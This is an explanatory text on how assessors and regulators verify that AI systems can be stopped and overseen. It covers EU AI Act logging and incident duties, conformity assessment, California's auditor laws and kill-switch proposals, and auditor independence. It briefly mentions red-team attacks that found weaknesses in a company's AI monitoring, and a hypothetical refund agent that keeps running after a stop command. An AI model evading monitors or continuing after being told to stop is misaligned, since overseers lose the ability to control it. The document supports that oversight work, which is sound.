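In April 2021, after this review, airlines again parked about 100 of the aircraft because a manufacturing change had caused an unrelated electrical problem. A decision to restart a system should therefore state which fault the evidence covers, and it has to be possible to stop the system again once it is running.

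Twenty months would be far too long to keep most software shut down. A shop could restart its refund agent after a day if it has found the cause of the failure, replayed the cases that led to wrong refunds, and watched the agent handle real cases without payment access. The conditions for restarting should be stricter if another failure could kill someone or if nobody understands the first one.

### Turning logs and incident reports into new tests

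Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and support monitoring by the provider and deployer. The article does not expressly require a record of stop commands, so the provider should add these to the records, along with overrides, failed attempts, the time the system came to rest and anything that restarted by itself.

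The Act requires these logs to be kept for at least six months. A hospital that keeps them only that long and reviews its stops once a year would lose half of the evidence before looking at it. Subject to privacy law, it should keep the entries about interventions longer or review them more often.

Real interventions can correct the assumptions behind earlier tests. If the pump operators' slowest real decisions take 100 seconds, the utility should use that figure in its time budget instead of the one from its trials. If a refund agent continues after a stop because of a situation that no test covered, engineers should reproduce the failure, repair the stop and add the situation to the tests. A real stop that works is also useful, but it is only one result, and people may have noticed that fault unusually early.

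*Near misses* are more common than serious harm and can teach the same lesson. They include a stop that came late but hurt no one, an alarm that staff dismissed and later found to be real, and a time when someone wanted to halt the system but did not dare. Logs will not record the last of these, so staff have to report it, and they are unlikely to do so if the report goes to the manager who discouraged them. American pilots can send such reports to NASA instead of the regulator that licenses them, and a hospital could similarly have someone outside the ward receive them.

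The AI Act's reporting duty does not cover most near misses. Article 73 applies to *serious incidents*, in which a system's failure leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a stop fails and a nurse happens to save the patient, the manufacturer may have nothing to report under that article, even though the next patient is in the same danger.

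The provider must report a serious incident to the national authority once it has established a link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. In a drill, staff can test whether they would meet these deadlines by writing a report from the logs alone, which quickly reveals missing times and names.

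The provider must also investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authority. An urgent halt is still allowed, but the rule is a reason to refuse the technician's offer to restart the server at half past three, and to keep a copy of the faulty version before installing a fix over it.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about its system's performance, including information from deployers, for as long as the system is in use. The manufacturer can therefore notice problems that no single hospital can. If an expired certificate blocks the stop command in one hospital, the manufacturer should ask every other hospital with the same version to test its own stop command that day.

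## Getting independent confirmation

Most evidence that a stop works comes from the company that built it. OpenAI measured its own 35-second halt, and Knight Capital reviewed its own controls before losing $460 million. In CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan objects to letting the industry "grade its own homework". An outside assessor has less to gain from a passing result, but can confirm only what the company lets them see.

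### Reading, watching, testing and staying

Suppose a hospital asks an assessor to confirm that its staff can shut down the system that warns nurses when patients are getting worse.

| What the assessor does | What this can confirm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents | The hospital set limits, trained its staff and kept test records | The system on the wards differs from the one in the file |
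| Watches a test | The stop worked that day for those staff | Staff practised an easy case, or failed several times before the assessor arrived |
| Runs a test | The stop works in situations that the assessor chose | Situations the assessor did not think of, and faults that develop later |
| Stays in the hospital | How staff treat alarms, updates and doubts on ordinary nights | Faults on the manufacturer's servers, and bad habits the assessor has come to share |

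Reading the documents takes little effort and is a good way to find contradictions. For example, the night nurse's job description may let her suspend the system while the list of user accounts gives that permission only to administrators. But the assessor needs the raw records as well as the summary. If the file lists 60 successful stop tests and six of them have no matching entry in the system's logs, a random sample of ten has a 68% chance of including at least one of the six. A sample of 20 raises this to 92%. The assessor should pick the sample, because the hospital may know which entries to avoid.

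Assessors learn the most from running a test when they try to make the protection fail. Axios reported that METR found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it. An observer at Anthropic's own test would have learned only how the monitor handled the attacks the company had prepared.

Some failures leave no records and can't be tested for, such as when a nurse wants to halt the system but doesn't dare. An assessor who works alongside her for two months may hear about it. But that assessor may also stop noticing that everyone silences a certain alarm, so the organisation that sends assessors should rotate them.

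### Who assesses a high-risk system in the EU

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the EU market. Buscemi and colleagues distinguish two procedures under the AI Act. The provider checks its own system under Annex VI, while Annex VII requires a check by a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved. Article 43 determines which procedure applies.

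| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and the other uses in Annex III, apart from biometrics | The provider |
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system whose provider has not | A notified body, or the market surveillance authority if the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities |
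| Medical device or other product under the legislation in Annex I | The body that the product's own law requires, which also checks the AI Act's requirements |

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission can adopt common specifications as a substitute when a standard is missing.

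A loan-scoring model can therefore reach a bank even though no one outside the provider has tried to override it. The bank can still ask for an outside test before buying, and would be wise to if it lacks the staff to run its own.

In a self-assessment, the provider confirms that its quality management system complies with the Act and examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures, along with test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Since Article 9 requires testing against thresholds set in advance, the documentation should also contain measured results for the stop and the override.

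A notified body examines the same documentation but can also demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. After issuing a certificate, it periodically audits the provider's quality management and may test the system again. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons.

Neither annex expressly requires anyone to press the stop button. A notified body could approve it based only on a convincing report from the provider. Published guidance does not necessarily require a test either. The mapping by Buscemi and colleagues lists seven checks under human agency and oversight, all of them controls like the one for manual override, so a provider could complete that part without stopping the system.

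A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For a system that keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. The assessor should therefore ask for evidence that the stop works across the whole range of planned changes, because there may be no requirement to examine it again when those changes happen.

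### Technical standards and missing pass marks

Two technical documents are supposed to make human oversight easier to assess. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have drafted prEN 18229-1, the part of their trustworthiness framework that covers logging, transparency and human oversight, which correspond to Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act. The other document is ISO/IEC 42105, an international project on human oversight that Langer and colleagues cited as a committee draft in 2025.

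Neither document sets a binding pass mark for assessors in late 2026. The letters "pr" indicate a draft European standard, and following a draft creates no presumption of conformity. Following an international standard does not create one either, unless the EU adopts it as a harmonised standard. A provider that advertises compliance with either document should be able to name the version, clause and test result it relies on.

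Until a harmonised standard or common specification covers the requirements, providers of biometric systems have to use an outside body instead of self-assessment.

It is uncertain how much a finished standard will help. A standard that asked only for a stop control and a trained overseer would not give the assessor key figures, such as the longest acceptable stopping time or the share of errors an overseer may miss. Langer and colleagues warn that uncertainty about what counts as compliance may keep small businesses from using AI systems at all, because they have no compliance department to work it out.

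Until better standards exist, the assessor and the provider can agree on pass marks in writing before testing. They can derive the marks from the hazard, as in the 180-second limit for the town's pumps, or borrow a figure from a regulated sector, such as the EU trading rules' stress test at twice the recent peak load. The assessor should refuse a pass mark that merely matches what the system already achieves.

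Independent evaluators need standards too. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting such standards. Nearly 30 countries support an international statement calling for independent AI evaluations.

### California's order and auditor laws

California has done more than most governments to decide who may check an AI company's claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind the state's 2025 law SB 53. The state relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and it gives public bodies the means to verify that evidence. This requires enough competent verifiers, and Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its assessment system.

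On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about verifiers. One of them, SB 813, lets California's Government Operations Agency designate *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications and its proposed measurements and methods. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation for reasons such as misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor security.

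AB 1405 covers auditors more broadly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public will be able to report misconduct, and auditors who violate the law can be removed from the registry and referred to the attorney general. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) adds that auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must set out the audit's scope, results and recommended repairs, so a reader can see whether the auditor examined the stop mechanism.

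Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. Companies do have one reason to take part. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed a recognised standard, though the audit does not settle the case.

A covered audit also does not have to include a stop test, because it concerns the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and California has no general requirement to provide a stop. SB 53 offers one basis for a test, because it requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish. If a developer promises in its framework to halt a dangerous model within an hour, an auditor can check whether the developer is able to do so. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises.

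Newsom's order of 18 September deals with stopping more directly. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked for recommendations by 16 November on four possible changes to the law:

- placing verification organisations on site at large AI developers for periodic audits
- having them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most capable models, with a verification organisation checking "on an ongoing basis" that it works
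- widening the incidents that developers must report to include loss of control

Some of these measures were in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Ongoing checks would be much better than the approach in the federal AI Kill Switch Act, which would have officials verify compliance only after an emergency order. But Newsom's order requires the state to study a kill switch, not companies to build one, and doesn't specify a stopping time or number of trials.

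It also brings forward deadlines in the auditor laws. The agency must publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 instead of 1 January 2028, and set up the registry by 1 December 2027 instead of 1 January 2029.

### What the November recommendations would change

Newsom's 18 November recommendations would replace much of the voluntary system with mandatory requirements. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training and use, and verified protocols for shutting models down. Developers of large systems would have to show that they can carry out a shutdown, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

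UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into test procedures and assess developers continuously. They would need sufficient access to the models and would give regulators their unredacted findings.

| Document | What an outsider would verify | Who would do it and how | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
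| SB 813 | The risks of an AI system or model | A designated organisation, using the methods it proposed to the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; companies may decline |
| AB 1405 | Controls that state law requires | A registered auditor, in a signed report | Auditors must register from 2029; companies may decline |
| Executive order | Whether a kill switch works | A verification organisation, on an ongoing basis | A request for recommendations |
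| November recommendations | Compliance with state standards, including shutdown protocols | Licensed organisations, through continuing tests | Needs new legislation |

A demonstration could be weak evidence if the developer chooses the model, the time and the staff. The legislature could prevent this by letting the verification organisation choose them and requiring it to confirm the halt with its own measurements.

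The recommendations would also let state officials order a halt when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people will lose control of a model. CalMatters describes this power as meant for cases where the company refuses to act. The order would take effect immediately, although the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order when the danger has passed.

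This proposal fills two gaps in the federal bill, which requires an incident to have occurred and sets no conditions for lifting an order. It would also produce evidence, because the state's emergency office would have to investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. If a stop worked in a demonstration but took six hours in an emergency, the investigation would lead to a better test.

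The recommendations concern only catastrophic risks, so they would not directly help a bank or a hospital. They are also not yet law. State legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

### Illinois, the White House and evaluators inside the companies

Three other arrangements from 2026 would also bring outsiders in, with different strengths.

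| Arrangement | How often | Can anyone enforce it? | Main weakness for checking a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audits under Illinois SB 315, from 2028 | Yearly | Yes, it is a law | A developer may release several models between audits |
| External auditor under the White House accord of 29 September | Depends on the company | No, it is voluntary | The accord does not mention halting a system |
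| Evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Continuously, while the company admits them | No, it is a promise | The company decides what they may see |

The Illinois audits have the firmest legal basis, but auditors measure a company against its obligations, so they will check the stop mechanism only where the law or the company's own safety framework calls for one. Under the accord, six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures could reveal that nobody in the company is responsible for shutdown, but they would provide little evidence of whether the shutdown works.

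Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could have helped in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff decided that a suspicious test did not need to be stopped. An annual auditor would have read about that decision months later, and only if the staff had recorded it. For the promise to be useful, the evaluators' contract must let them read alerts, run a stop test without advance approval and report a failure outside the company. Under California's idea of placing licensed organisations on site, these organisations would also observe continuously, and the company could not withdraw their duties.

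### When the company pays its assessor

Evaluators usually work under contract to the company they evaluate, which Bauer-Kahan regards as a possible conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI labs so that the labs keep working with them, CalMatters reports.

SB 813 allows verification organisations to charge market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. This prevents a bonus for a pass, but an auditor who fails a stop function may still lose next year's contract. AB 1405 bars auditors from assessing their own earlier work. It also bars them from assigning anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months.

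The law does less to stop auditors from going to work for the company they audited. An earlier version would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after an audit. The enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the company a week after it ends.

The November report proposes that the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who are not independent enough. It also suggests that California consider having officials assign auditors to companies. Assignment is the better remedy because it stops companies from replacing strict auditors. The state would still need licensing, because officials could assign someone incompetent. Nobody has yet tried either remedy on an AI company under these laws.

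### Tests that everyone expects

Companies can prepare for an announced test by choosing their best staff, pausing other work and repairing faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Such preparation can hide serious violations. The certification body TÜV Rheinland assessed the quality system of PIP, a French company that filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. According to a 2017 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice, TÜV made eight visits, all announced in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

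The EU's Medical Device Regulation now requires notified bodies to make unannounced audits at least once every five years. This rule can apply to AI software that counts as a medical device, but one unannounced audit in five years is very little for software that changes every month.

A single surprise test may not be enough to check human overseers either. Suppose the water utility has six pump operators, two of whom regularly take longer than the 85 seconds available. If the utility knows the date, it can put a quick operator on duty. One visit on a random shift has a one in three chance of finding a slow operator, and three independent visits have about a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³). The assessor should combine a few surprise visits with trials of all six operators. To protect the public, the utility can agree to a test within a period of several weeks without being told the day, and a senior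 manager can be allowed to call it off.

### Secret reports and disruptive tests

Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some findings private, since details of how to disable a stop could help an attacker. They may also want to hide an embarrassing result. SB 813 lets a verification organisation redact its annual report to protect trade secrets or security, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Giving regulators unredacted findings, as the November report proposes, would let them check whether a redaction was justified.

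A public summary can be useful without revealing weaknesses. It should state the version and stop sites the assessor covered, the number of trials and failures, the longest stopping time, and any access the company refused. Without these details, a customer cannot tell how thorough the assessment was.

Tests on a live service can also hurt the people who depend on it. At the hospital, the assessor can first test a copy of the warning system, then suspend the real one on a single ward with extra nurses present. The utility can schedule a full stop during planned maintenance, when the reservoir is full.

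A model developer has a harder problem because a complete halt would cut off every customer. A developer that runs a model on 20 groups of servers could move customers off one group at a time and halt that group, covering all 20 over several months. This would find a fault like the missing update on Knight's eighth server. It would not show that a single command reaches all 20 groups at once, so the assessor should also send a harmless signal to all the groups and check that each receives it. The report should state that nobody has tested a complete halt or a restart from one.

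### The evidence file

The assessor should ask for the file before visiting, because gaps in it show where to test. The items below apply to any high-risk system, though a small company's file can be much shorter than a hospital's.

| Item | What the assessor checks | Finding that justifies refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and legal duties | Each serious way the system can cause harm, and the intervention meant to prevent it | A serious harm has no intervention, and the provider cannot explain why |
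| Specification | The trigger, time limit, safe state and restart conditions | There is no measurable limit, or the limit is longer than the time before harm |
| Stop sites and dependencies | Who controls each site, and what the stop needs in order to work | The stop relies on the AI system's cooperation, or on a supplier with no duty to act |
| Test plan | The date, number of trials, choice of situations and pass marks | The provider set the pass marks after seeing the results |
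| Raw test results | Every trial, including failed and abandoned ones, against a random sample of logs | The provider left out failures, or the logs contradict the summary |
| The assessor's own test | A stop on the installed system, which a separate instrument confirms | The system misses its time limit, leaves its safe state or restarts by itself |
| Trials with overseers | Seeded errors, decision times and results for each shift | Overseers miss too many errors or decide too late, and nothing else prevents the harm |
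| Authority to intervene | Written permission, user accounts and the treatment of people who stopped the system before | The person on duty needs approval from someone who may be unavailable |
| Drills, incidents and near misses | What went wrong, who had to repair it and by when | A known failure that could defeat the stop remains unrepaired |
| Changes and maintenance | The version that staff tested, the version in use and the dates of proof tests | A change could have affected the stop and nobody has repeated the tests |
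| Restart | The evidence that staff need before switching the system back on, and who approves it | Someone can restart the system without establishing whether the fault is still there |
| Terms of the assessment | The fee, other business between the parties, and the access the assessor received | The company withheld something on which the conclusion depends |

For some gaps, the assessor should set a condition and a deadline instead of refusing approval. If a hospital forgot to record who attended a drill but has the full timings and has repaired every fault, the assessor can ask for better records at the next drill.

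The assessor should refuse confirmation when the system could cause serious harm and the evidence does not show that someone or something will stop it in time. If the town's pumps take 190 seconds to stop after a fault and the main bursts after 180, good training records and a well-written policy cannot make up for the delay. The assessor should also refuse when evidence is missing, because confirming an untested stop only repeats the provider's claim. The refusal should name the failed requirement and the test the system must pass before the provider applies again.
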